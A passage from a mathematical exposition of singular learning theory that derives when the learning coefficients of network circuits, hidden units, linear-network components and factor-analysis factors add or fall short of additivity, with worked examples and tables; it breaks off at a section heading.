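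If the model is a forest, several trees with no edges between them, the trees are independent models and Drton and colleagues add their coefficients. They use the results in a criterion called singular BIC, which replaces half the number of parameters with the learning coefficient. The right coefficient depends on which edges are absent in the true distribution. The statistician does not know this, so the criterion averages over the possibilities.

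In one simulation, Drton and colleagues generated data from a five-leaf tree in which one leaf was independent of the others, and compared singular BIC with ordinary BIC for choosing among 34 candidate forests. With 75 observations, singular BIC chose the smallest correct model more often than any other model in 100 repetitions. Ordinary BIC tended to choose models that were too simple, even with 125 observations. In larger trees with 10 or 11 leaves, singular BIC did better in smaller samples, while ordinary BIC did slightly better in very large ones. They count only exact matches with the true forest as successes, which they acknowledge is a demanding standard.

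## Circuits with separate weights and a shared output

Two circuits in one network often add their results into the same output. Even if they share no weights, the sum rule does not apply directly, because an error in one circuit can cancel an error in the other. The learning coefficient of the pair is then at most the sum of the two circuits' coefficients, and it equals the sum if their errors cannot come close to cancelling.

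Let the network's output be $f_1(x,w_1)+f_2(x,w_2)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ share no coordinate, and let $(w_1^*,w_2^*)$ be the trained parameters. Suppose that the data are the trained network's outputs plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Circuit 1's deviation from its trained output is $g_1=f_1(x,w_1)-f_1(x,w_1^*)$, and $g_2$ is the same for circuit 2. Then

$$K=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|g_1+g_2|^2=K_1+K_2+\mathbb{E}[g_1\cdot g_2],\qquad K_i=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|g_i|^2 .$$

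Freezing circuit 2 at its trained weights makes $g_2$ zero and leaves $K=K_1$. So $\lambda_1$ is the local learning coefficient of circuit 1 with the rest of the network fixed, and $\lambda_2$ is the corresponding coefficient for circuit 2.

The cross term $\mathbb{E}[g_1\cdot g_2]$ is the only coupling between the circuits. It vanishes if they write to different output coordinates, since the dot product is then zero. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) starts from this case, with two modules whose outputs are concatenated and whose free directions do not interfere with each other. When the outputs are summed, the cross term can be nonzero and has to be analyzed.

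### An upper bound that always holds

For any two vectors,

$$|g_1+g_2|^2+|g_1-g_2|^2=2|g_1|^2+2|g_2|^2 .$$

The second square on the left is never negative, so dropping it gives $|g_1+g_2|^2\le 2|g_1|^2+2|g_2|^2$. Averaging over the inputs and halving gives

$$K\le 2(K_1+K_2).$$

By Lin's comparison rule, the coefficient of $K$ is at most that of $K_1+K_2$. Since $K_1$ and $K_2$ depend on different parameters, the sum rule applies to $K_1+K_2$. Therefore

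$$\lambda\le\lambda_1+\lambda_2 .$$

This bound holds for any inputs and whatever the circuits compute. For $k$ circuits, the factor 2 becomes $k$, and $\lambda$ is still at most the sum of the circuits' separate coefficients. Letting the weights of a second circuit vary therefore raises the coefficient by at most $\lambda_2$, the amount that circuit would add as an independent model.

### When the coefficients add exactly

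A lower bound on $K$ has to limit how negative the cross term can be. Define the correlation of the two deviations as

$$\rho(w_1,w_2)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g_1\cdot g_2]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}|g_1|^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}|g_2|^2}} .$$

Unlike the usual correlation coefficient, $\rho$ is computed without subtracting the means, so two nonzero constant deviations have $\rho=\pm1$. If either deviation is zero, $\rho$ is undefined, but the cross term is zero, so $K=K_1+K_2$.

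Suppose that $|\rho|\le 1-\delta$ for some fixed $\delta>0$ and all parameters near the solution. Since $\mathbb{E}|g_i|^2=2K_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}[g_1\cdot g_2]\;\ge\;-(1-\delta)\,2\sqrt{K_1K_2}\;\ge\;-(1-\delta)(K_1+K_2).$$

The second step uses $2\sqrt{K_1K_2}\le K_1+K_2$, which is the statement that $(\sqrt{K_1}-\sqrt{K_2})^2$ is not negative. Adding $K_1+K_2$ to both sides gives

$$K\ge\delta\,(K_1+K_2).$$

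$K$ now lies between two constant multiples of $K_1+K_2$. By the comparison rule, the two functions have the same coefficient and the same multiplicity:

$$\lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2,\qquad m=m_1+m_2-1 .$$

The correlation can be large, as long as it stays below some fixed bound less than 1, because $\delta$ only multiplies $K$ by a constant. For example, let each circuit have one adjustable weight and let the deviations have a constant correlation $\rho$, so that $K=\tfrac12(a^2+2\rho ab+b^2)$. The region where $K\le\varepsilon$ is bounded by an ellipse. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the ellipse gets longer and its area grows by a factor $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, but for any fixed $\rho$ below 1 the area is still proportional to $\varepsilon$.

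| Correlation | $\lambda$ | Area relative to $\rho=0$ | Reduction in free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 7.1 | 1.96 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 22 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | grows without limit as $\varepsilon\to0$ | about $\tfrac12\log n$ |

With a million observations, the complexity term for $\lambda=1$ is 13.8 nats, so even a correlation of 0.9 makes little difference. At a correlation of exactly 1, the reduction is about 6.9 nats and grows with the amount of data.

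The proof requires only $\rho\ge-(1-\delta)$, because positive correlations don't affect its validity. In practice, this condition is seldom much weaker than the two-sided bound $|\rho|\le 1-\delta$. If a circuit's output responds linearly to small weight changes, reversing a change reverses the deviation in the output, so a correlation near $1$ for one pair of changes implies a correlation near $-1$ for another.

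With more than two circuits, small correlations can accumulate. If every pair among $k$ circuits has $|\rho|\le r$, bounding each cross term in the same way gives

$$K\ge\bigl(1-(k-1)r\bigr)(K_1+\dots+K_k).$$

So ten circuits have additive coefficients if every pairwise correlation stays below a fixed bound smaller than 1/9. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the deviations are all uncorrelated, the coefficients are additive for any number of circuits.

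### How circuits cancel

Suppose the two circuits read independent inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. The cross term is then the product of the means, $\mathbb{E}[g_1]\cdot\mathbb{E}[g_2]$. If either deviation always has mean zero, this term vanishes and $K=K_1+K_2$ exactly. For a single output, $|\rho|$ is the product of two ratios, each the absolute value of a deviation's mean divided by its root mean square. If one of these ratios never exceeds 0.9, neither does $|\rho|$. The condition can therefore fail only if both circuits can produce deviations that are nearly constant across inputs.

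Biases produce exactly such deviations. Let the circuits be $a_1x_1+b_1$ and $a_2x_2+b_2$, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, and measure all four parameters from their trained values. Separately,

$$K_1=\tfrac12(a_1^2+b_1^2),\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(a_2^2+b_2^2),$$

so each circuit has coefficient 1. Together,

$$K=\tfrac12\bigl(a_1^2+a_2^2+(b_1+b_2)^2\bigr).$$

The output depends only on the sum of the biases. Raising $b_1$ and lowering $b_2$ by the same amount does not change the output, so $b_1-b_2$ is a free direction. Three squares remain, so $\lambda=3/2$ instead of 2. If we treat the output bias as a third component that belongs to neither circuit, the coefficients add again, with 1/2 for each slope and 1/2 for the bias.

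Biases in successive layers merge in the same way. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, calculates the learning coefficient of deep linear networks (networks without activation functions) that have a bias vector in every layer. A change of variables combines all the bias vectors into one at the output. With $H$ outputs, they add $H/2$ to the coefficient in total, regardless of the number of layers. For example, ten layers of width 100 have 1,000 bias parameters, which together add 50 to the coefficient.

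Cancellation can also happen when one circuit is much less sensitive to its weight than the other. Suppose that both deviations are multiples of the same function of the input, with sizes $a$ and $b^2$, and scale that function to have mean square 1. Then $K_1=\tfrac12a^2$ and $K_2=\tfrac12b^4$, with coefficients 1/2 and 1/4. The combined function is

$$K=\tfrac12(a+b^2)^2 .$$

Replacing $a$ with $u=a+b^2$ preserves areas and turns this into $\tfrac12u^2$, so $\lambda=1/2$, not 3/4. Moving $b$ away from zero causes an error if circuit 1 is frozen, but if circuit 1 can be adjusted, setting $a=-b^2$ removes the error. The best parameters then form a parabola.

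Other deviations along a single output direction show that the correlation condition is sufficient but not necessary.

| Sizes of the two deviations | $(\lambda,m)$ from the sum rule | Actual $(\lambda,m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1/2,1)$ |
| $a$ and $b^2$ | $(3/4,1)$ | $(1/2,1)$ |
| $a^2$ and $b^2$ | $(1/2,1)$ | $(1/2,1)$ |
| $a^2$ and $-b^2$ | $(1/2,1)$ | $(1/2,2)$ |

The deviations $a^2$ and $b^2$ have correlation 1 everywhere, but they can't cancel because both are nonnegative. The deviations $a^2$ and $-b^2$ cancel whenever $a=\pm b$. The square of their sum is $(a^2-b^2)^2=(a-b)^2(a+b)^2$, which is the cross-shaped function $u^2v^2$ in rotated coordinates, so the cancellation raises the multiplicity without lowering $\lambda$.

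None of these totals exceeds 1/2, and the same bound holds whenever the sum of the deviations takes both signs near the solution. The sum must then pass through zero, so the parameters with $K<\varepsilon$ include a layer around the zero set whose thickness is at least proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. This gives $\lambda\le1/2$ however many parameters the circuits have, so $\lambda$ can be less than the coefficient of one circuit alone. The complex sum rule in *Which powers of holomorphic functions are integrable?* similarly caps the threshold of the sum at 1, and squaring the sum to get $K$ halves that cap to 1/2.

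### What the condition requires of a real network

It is impossible to check the correlation for every pair of weight settings near a trained network, so a test on derivatives is more practical. Let $T_1$ be the set of linear combinations of the derivatives of the output with respect to circuit 1's weights, taken at the trained parameters, and define $T_2$ in the same way for circuit 2. To first order, every small deviation $g_i$ belongs to $T_i$.

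The correlation condition holds if the derivatives of the two circuits are jointly linearly independent. $T_1$ and $T_2$ then share only the zero function, so the smallest angle between them is positive. Independence also means that the first-order parts of the deviations never vanish, so the higher-order parts become negligible close to the solution.

When $T_1$ and $T_2$ do overlap, it is often possible to calculate the loss in $\lambda$. Graziani uses the constant rank theorem to show that if the derivative of a polynomial network's output has the same rank $r$ at all parameters near a solution, then $K$ behaves like a sum of $r$ squares and the local coefficient is $r/2$. Applying this argument to each circuit and to the pair gives

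$$\lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2-\tfrac12\dim(T_1\cap T_2),$$

provided that none of the three ranks changes near the solution. In the bias example, the two sets share the constant functions, which have dimension 1, and the formula gives $2-\tfrac12$. It does not apply to $a$ and $b^2$, because the derivative of $b^2$ is zero at the solution and nonzero nearby.

The hidden units of a network with one hidden layer are circuits of this kind, since each has its own weights and adds to the shared output. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, considers such networks with $N$ inputs, $M$ outputs, activation function $\sigma$ and no biases. Unit $i$ has input weights $b_i$. If the functions $\sigma(b_i\cdot x)$ and $\sigma'(b_i\cdot x)\,x_j$ are linearly independent across all units $i$ and inputs $j$, the rank is $(M+N)$ times the number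 of units. Without spare units, each unit therefore adds $(M+N)/2$ to the learning coefficient. With ten inputs and three outputs, each unit adds 6.5.

*Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) cites an earlier proof that, for a shallow network of sigmoidal units, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite exactly when the network is irreducible, meaning that it has no redundant units. So the coefficients of the units add as long as none is redundant.

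In a network with one input and one output, a single tanh unit with nonzero weights has learning coefficient 1. If we add a spare unit whose output weight $a_2$ is zero and freeze the first unit, the spare unit has coefficient 1/2, because only $a_2$ affects the loss to leading order. If the two units' input weights are neither equal nor opposite, the condition for additivity holds and the total coefficient is 3/2.

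If the input weights are equal, the first unit can adjust to cancel most of what the spare unit does. Let $\beta$ be the difference between the input weights after a small change. Expanding the output in powers of the changes shows that $K$ is comparable to

$$s^2+t^2+(a_2\beta^2)^2,$$

where $s$ is the change in the total output weight and $t$ is the first-order change from the input weights. The coefficient is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac54$, so the spare unit adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. Kurumadani's general formula, which is an upper bound, also gives 5/4 here, and it matches the exact value known for tanh.

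Whether learning coefficients add depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If the only inputs are $1$ and $-1$, then $a\tanh(bx)=x\,a\tanh(b)$, so every tanh unit produces a multiple of $x$. Two active units each have coefficient 1/2, and the pair also has coefficient 1/2, so the coefficients don't add. Kurumadani notes that the independence assumption needs separate treatment when the inputs are discrete.

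Units can also overlap when neither is redundant. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its weighted input is negative and passes it on unchanged otherwise. Suppose two units are on for exactly the same inputs, and small weight changes don't alter this. On those inputs, each unit contributes a matrix of rank 1 to the map from inputs to outputs, so in general each has coefficient $(M+N-1)/2$ and the pair has $M+N-2$. With ten inputs and three outputs, each unit has coefficient 6 and the pair has 11, which is 1 less than the sum. This difference in $\lambda$ corresponds to the two free directions that *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* finds for each such pair. In each direction, a small multiple of one unit's input weights is added to the other's, and the output weights change to compensate.

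*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* finds the same effect for two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. If two heads in a layer always attend to the same positions and have full-rank value matrices, there are $2d^2$ extra free directions, where $d$ is the dimension of a head, or 8,192 for $d=64$. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi divides the units into groups by segmenting the input space. Each group counts as one linear network, and the coefficients of the groups add.

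Networks trained on addition modulo $p$ are a well-studied case of parallel circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that earlier work consistently found disjoint circuits for different frequencies. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the score for a candidate answer $c$ to $i+j$ is a sum of terms $\cos(2\pi\nu(i+j-c)/p)$ over a few frequencies $\nu$. The product of two of these cosines with different frequencies averages to zero over all inputs and candidates, so changes in the strengths of two circuits are uncorrelated.

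Orthogonal trained outputs are encouraging, but they don't establish additivity, because the condition covers every small change to the weights. Changing a neuron's output weights can add any pattern over the candidates, including one at another circuit's frequency. Whether such changes can cancel depends on whether the neurons' activations are linearly independent as functions of $i$ and $j$, so the derivatives have to be tested too.

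### Softmax outputs

Classifiers and language models usually produce a score, or logit, for each possible answer and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If $p_c$ are the trained network's probabilities and $g=g_1+g_2$ is the deviation in the logits, then

$$K=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\log\sum_c p_c\,e^{g_c}-\sum_c p_c\,g_c\Bigr]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_{c\sim p}(g_c)\bigr].$$

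The variance is the mean square of $g$ after subtracting its average over the answers, so any part of the deviation that is constant across answers does not affect it. Aoyagi proves the corresponding result for a model with Gaussian noise added to the probabilities, where only the differences between logits affect the coefficient.

Subtracting an average is linear, so the adjusted deviations of the two circuits still add. Both derivations therefore apply to the adjusted deviations if the probabilities stay above some positive constant. The probabilities weight some answers more than others, which can change $\delta$ but not whether a positive $\delta$ exists.

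With the adjustment, a bias that a circuit adds equally to all logits contributes nothing to the learning coefficient, because it has no effect on $K$. If each circuit instead has a separate bias for each of $C$ answers, the biases together contribute $(C-1)/2$, compared with $C/2$ under squared error.

Softmax can also correlate the effects of two circuits that would otherwise be uncorrelated. Suppose one circuit changes only the first logit, by $a$, and the other changes only the second, by $b$. Under squared error these are separate outputs, and $\lambda=1$. With softmax and only two answers, the probabilities depend only on $a-b$, so $\lambda=1/2$. With $C$ equally likely answers, the correlation between the adjusted deviations for $a,b>0$ is $-1/(C-1)$, which is $-1/2$ for three answers and negligible for a vocabulary of 50,000. The two coefficients add for any $C$ above 2 because the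 correlation is then not exactly $-1$.

If there is one such circuit for every answer, however, raising all $C$ logits together changes nothing, so the total is $(C-1)/2$ instead of $C/2$. The pairwise correlations are small, but they add up to a complete cancellation because they are exactly at the limit $1/(k-1)$ for $k=C$ circuits.

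## Circuits built from the same weight matrices

The learning coefficient of a two-layer linear network has an exact formula, so we can see in detail what happens when modules overlap. The network multiplies its input by a matrix $A$ and the result by a matrix $B$, with no activation function in between. With $M$ inputs, $H$ hidden units and $N$ outputs, $A$ is an $H\times M$ matrix and $B$ is $N\times H$. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, because the rank of $BA$ is at most $H$.

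Suppose the true map from inputs to outputs is a matrix $C$ of rank $r\le H$, and the outputs have Gaussian noise. Then $C$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one matrices $b_ia_i^\top$, the modules, each of which maps one weighted combination of the inputs to one pattern of outputs. All $r$ modules are necessary, since a sum of fewer rank-one matrices would have rank below $r$. But they need not have separate weights, because a trained network can spread each module over all of its hidden units.

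If no input is a linear combination of the others, $K$ lies between two constant multiples of $\|BA-C\|^2$, the sum of the squared errors in the entries of the map. The learning coefficient therefore depends only on $M$, $N$, $H$ and $r$.

### The formula

*Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (Aoyagi and Watanabe, 2005) derives the coefficient for every combination of the four numbers. The table follows the layout in *Learning under Singularity* (Liu and Suzuki, 2024).

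| Condition | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| None of the conditions below, $M+N+H+r$ even | $\tfrac12MN-\tfrac18(M+N-H-r)^2$ | 1 |
| None of the conditions below, $M+N+H+r$ odd | the same plus $\tfrac18$ | 2 |
| $N+r>M+H$ | $\tfrac12(HM-Hr+Nr)$ | 1 |
| $M+r>N+H$ | $\tfrac12(HN-Hr+Mr)$ | 1 |
| $H+r>M+N$ | $\tfrac12MN$ | 1 |

The formula looks arbitrary, but one can recover all of it by counting free directions. Take a solution at which $A$ has rank $s$ and $B$ has rank $t$. Small changes $dA$ and $dB$ change the product, to first order, by

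$$dB\,A+B\,dA.$$

The first term can be any $N\times M$ matrix whose rows are combinations of the rows of $A$, which gives $Ns$ dimensions. The second can be any matrix whose columns are combinations of the columns of $B$, which gives $Mt$ dimensions. The two spaces overlap in $st$ dimensions. So to first order, the product changes along $Ns+Mt-st$ independent directions in weight space and stays constant along the rest.

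Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, explains how to turn such a count into a coefficient. Where the set of solutions is smooth, the local coefficient is at most half the number of directions that are not free, and it is exactly half if $K$ curves upward in all of them. In the linear network, this happens where $s+t$ is as large as possible. The two ranks can add up to at most $H+r$, because otherwise the product would have a rank above $r$. The learning coefficient is therefore

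$$\lambda=\min_{s+t=H+r}\ \tfrac12\,(Ns+Mt-st),$$

where $s$ lies between $r$ and $M$, and $t$ lies between $r$ and $N$.

The rows of the table correspond to where this minimum falls. In the first two rows, the best split of $H+r$ is within the limits. If the sum of the four numbers is odd, two neighbouring splits tie, and the two families of solutions give $m=2$ where they meet. In the third and fourth rows, the best split without the limits would give one matrix a rank below $r$, so the minimum is at the limit, where that matrix has rank $r$ and the other has rank $H$. In the last row, there are enough hidden units for both matrices to have the largest rank their shapes allow, and all $MN$ entries of the product can vary independently.

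For example, let $M=N=H=10$ and let the true map be zero. The first-order count gives $50-\tfrac12st$ when the ranks $s$ and $t$ of the two matrices sum to 10. If one matrix is zero and the other is invertible, the local coefficient is 50. If both have rank 5, it is 37.5, which is also the global value. All these solutions compute the same function. The count fails at solutions whose ranks sum to less than 10, such as the one where both matrices are zero, because it misses higher-order constraints. The exact formula shows that no such solution has a coefficient below 37.5.

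### Components without spare units

Now let $M=N=10$ and give the network exactly as many hidden units as the true map has components, so that $H=r$. The formula becomes

$$\lambda=\frac{r(20-r)}{2}.$$

| Components $r$ | $\lambda$ | Added by the last component | $r$ times the cost of a single component | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 8.5 | 19 | 1 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 7.5 | 28.5 | 3 |
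| 5 | 37.5 | 5.5 | 47.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 95 | 45 |

A single component has 20 weights and one free direction, since doubling $a_1$ and halving $b_1$ leaves the product unchanged. The other 19 directions each add 1/2 to the learning coefficient, for a total of 9.5. Ten components would have a total learning coefficient of 95 if they were independent models, but in one network the total is 50.

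The shortfall is exactly 1 for each pair of components, and ten components form 45 pairs. The cause is the same as for two ReLU units that are on for the same inputs: each pair has two extra free directions, which lower the coefficient by 1/2 each. Let $h_1=a_1^\top x$ and $h_2=a_2^\top x$ be the activations of two hidden units, so that the output is $b_1h_1+b_2h_2$. For any number $c$,

$$b_1h_1+b_2h_2=b_1(h_1+c\,h_2)+(b_2-c\,b_1)\,h_2 .$$

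Varying $c$ mixes $h_2$ into the first unit, which gives one of the two directions. Swapping the units' roles gives the other. Neither direction exists while one of the components is frozen.

This agrees with the overlap rule for circuits that share an output. To first order, component $i$ can change the map by $u\,a_i^\top+b_i\,v^\top$ with any vectors $u$ and $v$. Components 1 and 2 can both produce the changes $b_1a_2^\top$ and $b_2a_1^\top$, so their sets of derivatives overlap in two dimensions and the coefficient is lower by 1. A new component overlaps with $k$ existing ones in $2k$ dimensions, so it adds $9.5-k$ to the coefficient.

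Comparing dimensions shows more directly why the last component adds so little to the learning coefficient. The $10\times10$ matrices of rank at most 9 form a set of dimension 99, and all $10\times10$ matrices form a space of dimension 100, so the tenth component adds only one dimension.

The components are interchangeable, so whether one adds 9.5 or 0.5 to the learning coefficient depends on how many others are present, not on which component it is. With a million observations, the only component in a network has to lower the expected loss by about $1.3\times10^{-4}$ nats per observation to justify its complexity, whereas a tenth component has to lower it by only $7\times10^{-6}$. Unlike independent modules, these components can't be judged individually.

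Remixing also makes it harder to identify a module with a group of parameters. After the mixing in the equation above, removing the first hidden unit removes $b_1(h_1+c\,h_2)$, which involves both components. The mixing leaves the map and the learning coefficient unchanged, but ablating single units gives a different result.

### The cost of idle capacity

Networks usually have more hidden units than they need. With $M=N=H=10$, the first two rows of the formula apply at every rank.

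| True rank $r$ | $\lambda$ with $H=r$ | $\lambda$ with $H=10$ | Cost of the spare units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 40 | 30.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 42 | 24 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 47 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Most of the complexity of the network with ten hidden units comes from having the weights at all. When the true map is zero, the network's learning coefficient is three quarters of its value at full rank. Adding one component to the true map raises the coefficient by 2.5, rather than 9.5. A second component adds 2, and all ten together add 12.5.

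These increases compare one network on different tasks. They do not measure a marginal cost $\Delta\lambda$, which compares two models on the same data. To find the marginal cost of an idle unit, fix the true rank at $r$ and raise the number of hidden units from $r$ to $r+1$. The formula gives

$$\Delta\lambda=\frac{10-r}{2}.$$

At $r=0$ this is 5. With a single hidden unit and a true map of zero, $K$ is comparable to $|a|^2|b|^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the unit's ten input weights and ten output weights. Each factor has coefficient 5, so the product rule gives the pair $(5,2)$. An idle unit adds less to the learning coefficient than a used one because either set of weights can be far from zero if the other is close to zero. When the unit carries a component, all 20 weights matter and only the rescaling direction is free.

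Further idle units add less and less to the learning coefficient. For a true map of zero, five hidden units have a total coefficient of 22, ten have 37.5 and twenty have 50, after which additional units add nothing. A network with at least 20 hidden units has $\lambda=50$ whatever the rank of the true map, so a task with more components does not raise its coefficient.

The same value of 50 applies to a network with a single $10\times10$ weight matrix, whose 100 weights form a regular model. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) use exact values for linear networks to test sampling methods. They point out that extra layers leave the set of available functions unchanged but make the set of optimal parameters much more complicated. Writing the map as a product of two matrices gives the network up to 100 additional weights, but the coefficient for a low-rank map is lower than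 50.

Idle capacity matters when statisticians choose the rank of a regression. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, list the learning coefficients for three inputs and five outputs. With three hidden units, the coefficients are 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 for true ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3. The ordinary Bayesian information criterion uses half the dimension of the model, which is 7.5 whatever the true rank. If the true rank is 1, the smallest correct model has coefficient 3.5. The ordinary criterion then penalizes the three-unit model by $4\log n$ more than the smallest correct model, although the correct difference in the leading term is $2\log n$. Drton and Plummer give this excess penalty as the theoretical explanation for the criterion's tendency to choose ranks that were too small in simulations.

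### The cost of absent connections

In the examples so far, components combined in one network have a smaller learning coefficient than the sum of their separate learning coefficients. One can also construct a comparison in which the combined coefficient is larger than the sum.

If two separate networks each have five inputs, one hidden unit and five outputs, and each learns a map of rank one, then each has coefficient $\tfrac12(5+5-1)=4.5$. The two models are independent, so their coefficients add up to 9. A single network that learns both tasks with ten inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs has a block-diagonal true map, in which the first five inputs affect only the first five outputs and the last five inputs affect only the last five outputs. This map has rank 2, so the coefficient is 18.

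The joint network has 40 weights instead of 20. The additional 20 are cross-connections, which link each hidden unit to the inputs and outputs of the other task. The separate networks lack these connections, but in the joint network they can take any value, so the data must constrain them to zero. Two combinations of them are free because of remixing. The other 18 each add 1/2 to the learning coefficient, which accounts for the difference of 9. At a million observations, that difference is about 124 nats.

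Connections that are possible but absent add more to the learning coefficient as the number of tasks grows. The total is $4.5k$ for $k$ separate networks of this size, and $4.5k^2$ for one network that has all the inputs and outputs and $k$ hidden units. For ten tasks, the totals are 45 and 450.

So whether the joint learning coefficient of two modules is more or less than the sum of their separate coefficients depends on the baseline. The joint coefficient of 18 is twice the total for the two small networks, but 1 less than the total of 19 for two rank-one components that each have access to all ten inputs and outputs. The upper bound for circuits with a shared output uses the second baseline, because it freezes one circuit and leaves every weight of the other adjustable. The first baseline is appropriate for deciding whether to merge two networks, and the second for deciding whether to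 add a component to a network that already has all the inputs and outputs.

The separate networks have a lower learning coefficient because their architecture is restricted. An unrestricted network that learns a block-diagonal map gets no such reduction. With ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden units, every map of rank 2 has coefficient 18, whether or not it separates into blocks.

A restriction on the signs of the weights can remove the benefit of remixing. In non-negative matrix factorization, every entry of $A$ and $B$ must be at least zero. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2016) gives the reduced-rank coefficient as a lower bound on this model's learning coefficient. The bound makes sense because the restriction removes near-optimal parameters and adds none.

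In the block-diagonal example, suppose all the weights within each task are positive. The non-negative model excludes the remixing directions because they lower some cross-connections below zero. Two cross-connections that affect the same entry of the map can no longer cancel, because both contributions are non-negative. All 20 cross-connections therefore add 1/2 each to the learning coefficient, which is $9+10=19$, the sum of the coefficients of two single components in the larger network.

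### Deeper linear networks

Aoyagi gives a formula for linear networks with any number of layers. If one of the layers has exactly $r$ units, the coefficient without biases is $\tfrac12r(M+N-r)$, whatever the depth. This again follows from counting. An extra hidden layer of width $r$ adds $r^2$ weights but also $r^2$ free directions, because one can remix the units of that layer independently, so the coefficient does not change.

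Depth does matter when there is idle capacity. The table applies Aoyagi's formula, without biases, to networks in which every layer has ten units.

| Weight matrices | $\lambda$ at rank 0 | $\lambda$ at rank 1 | $\lambda$ at rank 10 | Increase from rank 0 to rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 40 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 33.5 | 36.5 | 50 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 34 | 50 | 20 |
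| 10 | 27.5 | 32 | 50 | 22.5 |

All five networks can compute the same maps, and at full rank they have the same coefficient. Unused capacity adds less to the coefficient in deeper networks, because a product of many matrices can be close to zero in more ways. The coefficient therefore rises more when a deeper network has to use that capacity. The first component adds nothing to the coefficient with one matrix, 2.5 with two and 4.5 with ten. Beyond ten matrices, the coefficient at rank 0 stays at 27.5.

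### Nonlinear networks

An activation function between the layers usually prevents remixing, since $\tanh(h_1+c\,h_2)$ is not a linear combination of $\tanh(h_1)$ and $\tanh(h_2)$. Under the independence condition given earlier, the coefficients of a tanh network's used units add. With ten inputs and ten outputs, each used unit contributes 10, so ten used units have a total coefficient of 100, twice that of the linear network.

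Kurumadani gives an upper bound on what spare units add to $\lambda$. The bound assigns a size to each possible constraint on the function. For tanh, whose power series contains $x$, $x^3$, $x^5$ and so on, a constraint on a linear term has size 1, a constraint on a cubic term has size 3, and so on. Kurumadani's method selects constraints from smallest to largest, as long as their total size does not exceed the number of input weights that belong to spare units and their count does not exceed the number of those units' output weights. The upper bound is half the number of constraints selected.

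With ten inputs, ten outputs and 20 spare tanh units, the budget and the demand are both 200. The 100 linear constraints, one for each input-output pair, use half the budget. The other half covers $100/3$ cubic constraints. The spare units therefore add at most $\tfrac12(100+33.3)=66.7$. The first ten units contribute at most 5 each to this bound, and the next ten about 1.7 each. As in the linear network, the bound on idle capacity grows more slowly as units are added.

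The bound is not always tight. For a linear network with $M=N=H=10$ and a true map of zero, Kurumadani's method gives 50, but the exact coefficient is 37.5. The 50 comes from solutions where one matrix is invertible and the other is zero, and the method misses solutions where the two matrices divide the rank between them. For ten tanh units that are all idle, the linear terms impose the same constraints as in the linear network, and the higher-order terms can only add to them, so by the comparison rule the local coefficient at zero weights is between 37.5 and 50.

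### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations among $p$ observed variables by $k$ hidden variables, called factors. The model's covariance matrix is $D+WW^\top$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances and $W$ is a $p\times k$ matrix of weights. The same matrix $W$ appears twice, so the weights of a factor cannot be large on one side of the product and small on the other. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, prove that if the true distribution has $r\le k$ factors and its covariance matrix is otherwise generic, then

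$$\lambda=\frac{p(k+2)+r(p-k+1)}{4},\qquad m=1 .$$

With ten observed variables and no spare factors, the noise variances add 5 to the learning coefficient, and the first three factors add 5, 4.5 and 4. Each pair of factors lowers the total by 1/2, half as much as a pair of components in a linear network. This is because only rotations of the factors leave $WW^\top$ unchanged, and two factors have a single direction of rotation.

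Idle factors again account for much of the coefficient. A model with three factors has coefficient 12.5 if the true number of factors is zero, and each factor that the data require adds 2, up to 18.5. The three idle factors account for 7.5 of the 12.5, which is more than the 6 added when the data require all three. If the true number is zero, a single idle factor adds 2.5, half as much as a single factor that the data require.

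The formula can fail when the covariance matrix is not generic. In a full analysis of the one-factor model, Drton and colleagues find special covariance matrices at which the coefficient is smaller than the formula gives.

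## Weak coupling between circuits and the amount of data

Two circuits with separate outputs are coupled if one takes an activation from the other as input. This kind of connection can raise the pair's learning coefficient, whereas coupling between circuits that add into a shared output can only lower it. The size of the increase need not depend on the connection's strength, because the coefficient describes the limit of infinite data. With a realistic amount of data, a weak connection may have no noticeable effect, in which case the circuits' coefficients add to a good approximation.

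### Free directions that interfere

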